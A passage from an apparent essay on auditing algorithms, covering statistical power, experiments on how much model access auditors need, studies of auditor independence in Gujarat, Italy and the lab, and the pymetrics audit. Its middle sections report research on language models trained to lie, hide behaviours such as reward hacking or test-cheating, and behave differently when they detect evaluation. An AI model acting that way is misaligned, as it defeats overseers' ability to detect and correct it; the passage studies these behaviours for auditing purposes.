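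The well-known audits all found something, which is partly why they are well known. A newspaper is unlikely to run a story about a tenant-screening program that turned out to be fine, and outside auditors have no general duty to register a test before they run it, so audits that find nothing can go unreported. Auditors also choose their targets. Imana and colleagues deliberately used adverts they expected to be skewed, which is sensible for testing a remedy but does not show how skewed the typical advert is. If 100 teams tested 100 perfectly fair systems at the usual 5% level of significance, about five would find a "bias" by chance, and those five would be the most likely to publish.

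Unpublished audits are not a strong reason to doubt the Facebook findings. Ali and colleagues used a stricter 1% significance level and corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Six years later, a largely different team still found racial skew in adverts without the correction system. Both papers also reported effects close to zero, such as the small gender skew in housing adverts. The unpublished audits give more reason to doubt the general assumption that an outside inspection will reveal a system's faults. How often inspections do so is unknown, because nobody has counted the inspectors who examined a faulty system and missed the fault.

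## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Nobody knows how many faults the auditors of Facebook's adverts or COMPAS missed, because nobody has a full list of either system's faults. A controlled study avoids this problem by giving an auditor a system built with a known flaw and checking the auditor's answer. The researcher then repeats the test with more or less access to measure how much access helps. Several such studies appeared in 2026, and their results support deep access less strongly than its advocates might have hoped.

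### Enough cases to see a gap

Some audits fail for want of cases, whatever the access. Suppose a hiring program selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The gap is 10 percentage points, but another hundred men and another hundred women would have produced a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from sample to sample:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}+\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{100}}=0.07$$

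A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points. The results from these 200 applicants are compatible with a program that heavily favours men and with one that slightly favours women, so an auditor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" even if the program were badly biased.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size (80% "power") at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many people in each group:

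$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2}\approx 385$$

The 0.84 comes from the 80% target. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, small gaps require large samples. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 people per group.

Reading the program's code does not give an auditor more applications to analyze. An auditor who can submit invented applications will quickly reach 385 applications, but one who depends on an employer's past applicants may never reach that number, particularly because hiring records often omit race or sex.

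### Access, data and computing power

The argument over auditing has mostly been about access, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked what else an auditor could use instead. Their auditors were small neural networks called probes, which they trained to carry out an audit. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the "hidden" layers are those between the input and the final answer. Each probe got its own combination of three resources:

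- Access, which started at the audited model's final answer and worked inward, one hidden layer at a time.
- Data, meaning the number of queries.
- Computing power, meaning the size of the probe.

The researchers ran each combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that did equally well. Where these exist, an auditor who can't get one resource can use another instead.

One task was to measure a fairness gap like the one in the hiring example. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on made-up data. Each classifier made a prediction from five features, one of which marked group membership. The probe had to estimate the difference between the two groups' average predictions from between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifier's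 internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

This is expected, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor needs only those outputs, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them. The benefit from computing power may be partly due to the experiment's design, since the probe had to learn from examples how to calculate the gap from a set of queries, whereas a human auditor would subtract one average from the other.

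Another task was to tell whether reported answers were genuine. The developer runs the auditor's query and passes on the result, and the probe has to decide whether the reported answer belongs to that query or to a different one. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 more small classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

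Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A yes-or-no prediction alone does not reveal which query produced it. The average score rose by 0.08 when the probe also saw the raw number behind the prediction. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. This brought the average to only about 0.69, although that figure includes probes with a single query per model. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

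So no amount of data could make up for the missing access on this task. This matters for the independence of evidence because an auditor who accepts answers secondhand cannot check them from the answers alone. An auditor who can run the model on their own computer does not need to detect substitutions.

The last task, detecting lies, used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took the conversations from an existing collection, in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC scores.

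| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer, the one closest to the output, helped more than having thirty times as much data. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average. How much access could add also depended on the model. Reading the replies alone gave a score of 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on the French model Mistral, which was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping. A law that set the required level of access from tests on one model could easily set the wrong level for another.

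Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data. In some, a model denied knowing the answer to a question when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In others, it contradicted its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

This fall in AUROC would produce many more false alarms. Suppose the suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold to catch 90% of lies. The probe would wrongly flag about 2% of honest replies at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 75% at 0.67. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, then out of 10,000 replies, the probe at 0.67 would flag 90 lies and more than 7,000 honest replies.

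On one kind of lie, two of the models scored no better than chance, and extra access or data sometimes made the probes worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor using a lie detector that scores 0.99 in the laboratory should therefore find out which kinds of lies it was trained on.

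The results for fairness gaps and reported answers come from toy models with five inputs and three small hidden layers, which are far simpler than commercial systems. The probes also trained on more than a thousand similar models for which the researchers already knew the right answer, an advantage real auditors lack. On the other hand, a better method might outperform these probes with the same resources. The sizes of the effects probably won't carry over to real audits. The reasons for them are more likely to, namely that a fairness gap is present in a model's outputs, but the outputs alone can't show whether they were reported accurately.

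### Searching for a planted flaw

A fairness audit starts with a definite thing to measure, but in other audits the auditor often doesn't know what is wrong and has to search for it. Researchers study this search with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a flaw and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective involving "reward hacking", which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send queries and read replies.

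This result is suggestive, but it rests on one black-box team's failure, and another such team might have succeeded. Because access to the weights came with access to the training data, the result also can't show which of them mattered. If the training data revealed the flaw, the game would support letting auditors see documents and data, but it wouldn't show whether they need to look inside the model.

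Sheshadri and colleagues designed *AuditBench* to address the problem of small numbers. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers could run each audit 16 times with each set of tools. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

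The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used a second AI model to write a large and varied set of prompts, and none looked inside the model being audited. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest models, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone, though nothing else helped much there either.

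One behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of the model, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. Two of the prompting tools each found it in 15 of 16, so the sparse autoencoder's improvement over conversation does not show that internal access was needed.

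Calling those prompting tools "black-box" understates the access they need. One forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor chooses, and another makes it write the user's side of the conversation. An ordinary chat window allows neither. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's internals but does need more control than a typical customer has, and the developer decides whether to grant it.

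Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why good tools so often failed to help. The auditor ignored some tools, followed false leads from others, and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from the right evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found patterns related to competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles. A stronger auditor would presumably make better use of its evidence, so these success rates reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as much as its access.

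### When internal access adds information

In principle, extra information can't hurt. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, state this as a theorem about an ideal auditor who makes perfect use of everything available. If $A$ is that auditor's accuracy at predicting the model's decisions without an internal tool, and $A'$ is the accuracy with one, then

$$0\le A'-A\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}I}$$

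Here $I$ is the information the tool gives about a decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's answers and explanations, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If $I$ is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot raise accuracy.

Many earlier demonstrations of internal tools have a weakness. If nobody checked whether asking the model would have worked, the tool may have got credit for a discovery that anyone could have made. Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by training 720 small language models to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, given facts such as its age and price. Each rule used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation,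 and some learned no explanation. The auditor, again an AI system, saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Truthful explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation, if any | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

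Relevance patching, the best of the internal tools, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. It helped by about four to six points whether or not the model's explanations were true, as an auditor would want from a tool that doesn't depend on them. Asking the model for explanations did at least as well when they were true, but slightly worse than no help when they were false. The margins of error are about two points either way, so small differences in the table mean little.

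Most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues traced this to what the tools detected. Relevance patching responded to whether a fact affected the decision, while the others mostly responded to which fact was present. A tool can show that a model has encoded an applicant's sex without showing whether sex affected the decision. When the rule involved four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing, even though the rules were simple and the model was small.

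Even these modest results depend on the flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. All three of their tools for examining the models' internals helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias.

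Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a flaw affects how easily auditors find it. Some training methods damage the model's other abilities. Some of Zhong and colleagues' models could barely explain themselves because they had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, one internal tool tended to improve most on those that had recovered the most general ability, though this correlation doesn't prove that the recovery caused the improvement. Still, a tool's poor score in one of these studies may partly reflect a badly made test model. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles the accidental flaws in commercial systems.

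### Is black-box access insufficient?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues described the limits of black-box testing and argued for giving auditors deeper access. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use those calculations to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person writing test questions would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to be able to retrain the model and see its training data. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found images of child abuse that had escaped earlier notice.

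Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that access to a model's internal activity can provide evidence that a fault is absent. A finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can never rule one out. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be much better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations.

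The logic is sound, but the favourable case will rarely arise. If a user says they are conservative, a capable language model will almost certainly represent that somewhere, whether or not it panders. The auditor then has to find out whether the model uses the information, and most of the tools in *Pando* did this poorly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen (who later worked on the experiments with Goyal) and Rohan Alur, argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs and has real advantages. It works on any kind of model, exposes fewer of the developer's secrets, and lets the auditor observe the system's actual behaviour. The paper leaves open when an auditor would need more. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

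Cen and Alur made a stronger claim, that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is hard to maintain for current language models, which often identify a situation as a likely test and sometimes behave differently as a result. Their test results are therefore weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Models can do worse in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests.

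The experiments most strongly support the claim that black-box access is insufficient when the auditor has to verify what the developer reports, because predictions alone were useless for that. They support it least for fairness gaps, which make up much of what auditors are asked to measure under discrimination law. There, an auditor would do better to ask for more cases than for more access. Support for the claim is intermediate for lie detection, because access to one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit, and a developer could provide that without handing over the model.

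For open-ended searches, the evidence so far favours better prompting over examining the model's internals. But *AuditBench* and *Pando* tested tools for interpreting a model, which are only part of what Casper and colleagues had in mind. Neither study let the auditor retrain the model, use its weights to search for inputs that make it fail, or read the developer's documents. Of these experiments, only the 2025 game gave auditors a model's training data, and its only comparison was a single team that worked without the data.

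## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of those access experiments used computer programs as auditors, so they left out the client that a human auditor usually has to please. Economists have measured how clients affect what auditors report, though they studied factory pollution, working conditions and town budgets, not algorithms.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A factory in the second-dirtiest category hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its chimney gases and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The High Court, which created the scheme, included sensible safeguards. Audit teams must have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years. No firm may audit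 the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

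The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial, starting in 2009, with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the ordinary system and made four changes for the other 233, which they picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
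- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the repeat measurement from the auditor's and dividing by the standard deviation of the repeat measurements for that pollutant. An auditor who reported 140 units when the college found 200 would score −0.6 if the standard deviation was 100. They averaged the scores for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

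Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems across all pollutants. The figures for the reformed system are approximate because they combine several regression estimates.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
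| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The gap disappeared for air pollutants but was still about 11 points for water pollutants.

Under the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had evidently made up numbers that were low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious. If factories had cleaned up only as much as the law demanded, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most factories already met, the repeat measurements would also have clustered just below the limit.

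Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system. So the auditors in the ordinary system could measure pollution and report it honestly, but chose not to. Unconscious loyalty to clients in general would not explain this very well, because the firms reported differently from plant to plant depending on the incentives.

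Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the ordinary system. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came mainly from the worst polluters. These plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

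### Why the trial cannot say which part worked

Every plant in the reformed system received all the reforms together, so nobody can separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without any checks, auditors could just pocket a higher fee. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business despite the checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

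There is some evidence on the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been drifting downwards, but rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, if nothing else changed at the same time. Late in the second year, when the colleges were checking plants in both systems, auditors who had recently been checked reported more accurately at plants in the ordinary system but not at those in the reformed one. They had probably learned that checks could now happen in the ordinary system too.

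The Gujarat trial changed who paid the auditors, but it also made lying much easier to detect, so it does not prove that auditors become honest once their clients stop paying them. It does show that a legal requirement for an outside auditor can produce mostly worthless reports. Before the trial, the regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not believe them.

### Choosing and paying in the laboratory

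Pensamiento and Valdés separated some of these influences in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*. A social audit checks working conditions and similar practices at a supplier, usually for the company that buys its goods. In the experiment, some participants played firms and others played auditors. The auditor saw a set of plates, some of them damaged, and had to report whether the firm was "good" or "bad". The plates were only an uncertain sign of which it was. The firm gained from a "good" report, and a non-profit organisation gained from an accurate one.

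The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, firms saw the auditors' past reports, chose an auditor and paid the fee. In the second, firms paid but the computer matched them with auditors at random. In the third, firms neither chose nor paid. The fee was 60 tokens in every case. The main study had 600 reporting decisions, six from each of 100 auditors. A follow-up with 90 auditors halved the financial advantage of being chosen.

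| Share of reports that said "good" | Firm chooses and pays | Firm only pays | Firm does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Follow-up | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Follow-up, when the evidence pointed to "bad" | 42% | 20% | 21% |

In the main study, auditors were clearly more lenient when firms could choose them, but payment alone made no detectable difference. In the follow-up, the overall differences were small enough to be due to chance. But when there was less than a one-in-three chance that the firm was good, which is where leniency does the most harm, auditors whom firms could choose were still significantly more lenient.

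The payoffs strongly favoured leniency. In the main study, an audit cost the auditor 50 tokens less if the firm with first choice picked them. If every auditor always reports "good", each has a 50% chance of being picked in the next round, worth 25 tokens on average, and an auditor who reports anything else loses that chance. A wrong report carried a 5% risk of a 25-token penalty, or 1.25 tokens on average. A purely selfish auditor would therefore always report "good", whatever the plates showed. Many participants did not, so they evidently cared about something besides money.

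Pensamiento and Valdés also asked whether the lenient auditors were engaging in motivated reasoning, which means coming to believe what it suits them to believe. Critics of auditing have long argued that auditors cannot help doing this for their clients. They found little sign of it. In the main study, auditors' average estimate of the chance that the firm was good was 63%, whether firms chose and paid the auditor or did neither. The extra leniency appeared when auditors themselves thought the firm was probably bad.

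Reciprocity, the wish to return a favour, has more support as an explanation for the leniency. In the main study, the difference between arrangements was significant among auditors who felt a strong obligation to the firm but not among those who felt a weak one. The follow-up results were similar but less clear. However, the auditors described their feelings after the experiment, and some may have reported a sense of obligation to explain a choice they had made for money. In the summary, Pensamiento attributes the leniency to both economic and reciprocal concerns.

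Letting firms choose their auditors would matter even if no auditor changed their behaviour, because firms pick lenient ones. Auditors who had reported "good" more than 80% of the time worked for the firm with first choice 65% of the time, compared with between 34% and 42% for stricter auditors.

The experiment had no arrangement in which firms chose the auditor without paying, so it can't show whether choice alone is enough. Paying also gave firms unusually little power over the auditor, because they could not reduce, delay or withhold the fee. The auditors received their evidence without any effort, so the experiment could not reproduce what many auditors apparently did in Gujarat, where they saved money by not taking measurements.

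### Random auditors for Italian towns

Italy has tried removing the choice of auditor on a much larger scale. Until 2012, mayors effectively chose the professional auditors who reviewed their municipalities' budgets. A reform replaced this choice with a random draw from a public list, but towns still paid the auditors under the same national fee rules. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so economists could compare towns that switched early with those that had not yet switched.

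In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that the draw ended many close ties between auditors and the towns they audited. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share reappointed fell from 57% to 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mostly because towns collected more property tax. The improvement was greater in towns with more undeclared buildings, where there was more tax to collect.

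Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They concluded that the randomly drawn auditors had made towns report their finances more truthfully. As further evidence, they compared the accounts with Benford's law, a pattern found in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, in which about 30% start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. Invented figures often don't follow this pattern. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy matched it more closely, but there was no effect across the country as a whole.

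Both studies take their results as evidence that independence works, although one found better accounts and the other found worse ones. Both could be partly right, because they define the surplus differently and compare the reformed towns with different groups. Vannutelli excludes central government transfers and interest payments from the surplus, while Barone and colleagues include them. Neither study had a second audit of the same accounts, which the Gujarat researchers used to tell honest auditors from lenient ones.

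The reform also proved politically fragile. In December 2019 large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### Fees, rotation and reputation

Evidence from ordinary commercial auditing is weaker, because regulators rarely change who hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that fees make raters more lenient, though companies that bring in a lot of business may also differ in other ways.

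The largest body of evidence on social audits conflicts with the laboratory result on payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, a comparison made clear in *What shapes the gatekeepers?* (Short, Toffel and Hugill). Suppliers that pay may often choose the auditor too, which would reconcile the two results. The suppliers that paid may also have had better factories. Until someone separates these explanations, it is too early to tell regulators that payment by the auditee is harmless.

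Rotation means making clients change auditors regularly, so that the two sides don't become too close. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, which gives rotation some support, but the factories might have fixed what the auditors found the first time. Rotation also loses knowledge, because a new financial auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a lot of work. In Italy, Vannutelli found that the benefits of random assignment increased with the auditor's expertise, so a regulator may have to give up some independence for knowledge.

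Rotation also does little to reduce leniency if the client chooses the next auditor. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when the trial began, and an auditor near that limit still needed other factories as customers. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but Congress did not require companies to change audit firms. According to Vannutelli, the rotation rules that followed had limited effect because a few firms dominate the market.

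Defenders of client-paid auditing argue mainly that auditors have reputations to protect. Clients pay for an auditor's credibility, the defenders say, so an auditor caught approving bad accounts would lose its business. A large firm would risk losing all its clients by doing a favour for one. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they add, citing recent American history, that concentration is not enough without regulatory oversight.

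The argument holds only if the people choosing the auditor want accuracy. A company raising money from sceptical investors may well want a strict auditor, because a lenient one would not convince them. A Gujarat factory had no such reason, because it needed a report only for a regulator who would barely read it. The firms in the laboratory checked the auditors' reputations carefully and hired the lenient ones.

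### From pollution readings to algorithms

These studies all concern other kinds of auditor, and no comparable experiment on algorithm auditors appears to have been published. Raji and colleagues looked to other fields for evidence on how to design algorithmic audits, and recommended that auditors be selected and paid independently.

The finding about choice probably carries over to algorithmic audits, because it depends on little that is specific to factories. A company that wants to sell hiring software and can choose among several auditors has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a dye works does. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, since it depends on how much business is at stake and how likely a false report is to be discovered.

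Algorithmic audits differ from pollution audits most in how easily a misleading audit can be detected. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditor at the same outlets, using the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks, and what counted as pollution was not in dispute. ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on most of the figures for COMPAS but disagreed about whether it was biased. An algorithm auditor may be able to favour a client without inventing any numbers, by choosing a flattering measure or leaving out a group of people for whom the system works badly. Anyone who repeated the same calculation would get the same result and miss the problem.

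A regulator could overcome part of this problem by fixing the measure in advance, as the Meta settlement did. The checker would still have to collect new evidence. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures from Meta's own data, which is like checking a pollution auditor's sums without visiting the factory. Imana and colleagues came closer to a Gujarat-style check by buying their own adverts. The company would also have to preserve the version of the system that the auditor tested, because an update could otherwise explain any difference between the auditor's results and the checker's.

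Random assignment and central payment also have practical limits. Random assignment needs a pool of competent, interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and Italy has over 150,000 registered accountants. Far fewer people can audit a large AI model, and each would need time to learn how the system works. Central payment can work with a small pool, but it needs a permanent source of money. The Gujarat researchers raised the funds themselves, and a lasting scheme would require a levy on companies or public spending.

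Researchers could now run an experiment on algorithm auditors, because they have models with known flaws, like those in *AuditBench*. They could give professional auditors the same flawed model and the same tools, and decide at random whether the developer chooses the auditor, only pays, or does neither. Auditors could privately record what they found before writing the official report. Comparing the two would show whether an auditor missed the flaw or found it and left it out of the report.

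## Audits that companies commission

No one has run such an experiment, so the evidence on commissioned algorithmic audits comes from individual cases and auditors' accounts of their work. Most of these audits stay confidential. Two makers of hiring software, pymetrics and HireVue, published theirs within a few months of each other, but they had bought very different services that were both called audits.

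### The pymetrics audit

An employer can use pymetrics to screen job applicants with twelve short games adapted from psychology experiments. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers play the games first. A predictive model learns how their play differs from other people's and then scores applicants by how closely they resemble the best performers.

The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a model passes 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, which satisfies the rule.

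In 2020 pymetrics engaged Christo Wilson and other computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether it kept this promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021, set out the five questions they had agreed to answer:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups that regulators use?
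- Do the models take race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying bad data?
- Could staff at pymetrics release an unfair model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the check?

The auditors read the code and found that it applied the rule correctly and did not feed race or sex into the models. They then manipulated the data on the supposed best performers, as a dishonest client might. Such a client might have one employee play the games 50 times, posing as 50 different people. None of the attacks worked, because the code either failed to find a fair model and stopped, or found one despite the bad data.

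On the fourth question, the auditors found that nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from skipping the fairness check and putting a biased model into use, a gap that no outsider could have seen. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

On the fifth question, the auditors looked at how pymetrics filled in missing results for players who had skipped part of a game. The company used the median of everyone's results, although some groups differed in how much data they were missing and how they played. The auditors repeated the fairness check with other ways of filling the gaps, and the impact ratios barely changed.

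These are real tests, and some could have embarrassed the client. The auditors also kept their methods secret from pymetrics, which made it harder for the company to prepare. But pymetrics supplied nearly all the evidence. It gave the auditors code from seven completed projects, five of which it had picked at random itself, and included the underlying data for only one. The auditors worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics had set up. They assumed the company was acting in good faith, and watched a live demonstration to confirm that the code matched what it used in practice.

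The auditors also could not check whether the players in pymetrics's fairness test, who had all volunteered their race and sex after earlier games, resembled the people who would apply for a given job. For reassurance, the auditors had to rely partly on a study by the company itself.

#### What the contract left out

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule itself or to test combinations of race and sex. This can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model passes these numbers:

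| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| Black applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | |

Half of each sex and half of each race pass, so every impact ratio the auditors had agreed to check is a perfect 1. But white women pass at two-thirds the rate of white men, and Black men at two-thirds the rate of Black women. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in combinations of race and sex but saw a legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise.

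The audit also didn't test whether the games identify good employees. Wilson told HR Brew that he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel qualified to judge (*What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022). He was open about this limit, but it is a large one, because choosing among enough applicants by lottery would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (2022), Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury proposed a way of auditing hiring tools that starts with the assumptions used to justify them.

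#### Payment and publication

The money went to the university as a grant, all of it before the auditors delivered their findings. They had considered working for free, but worried that this would restrict auditing to people who could afford it and exploit the graduate students on the team. Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits* includes the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for the company's competitors.

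The contract between pymetrics and its auditors let the auditors publish whatever they found, good or bad, after pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem. The company could review their documents but not change the conclusions. It had one section, which described how pymetrics trained its models, removed from the public version of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues.

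The academic paper drew more criticism than the report. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the chief executive, though according to a footnote they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. In an open letter described in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, many researchers in the field objected that pymetrics was marketing the work as a "third-party audit" when it had paid for the study and its staff had co-written the paper. Their objection to the label was fair, but the contract protected publication about as well as a contract can, and the auditors wrote the final report alone.

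### The HireVue audit

HireVue's software scored job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained about the software to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician well known for criticising algorithms. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, suggested that damage control may have been part of the company's motive.

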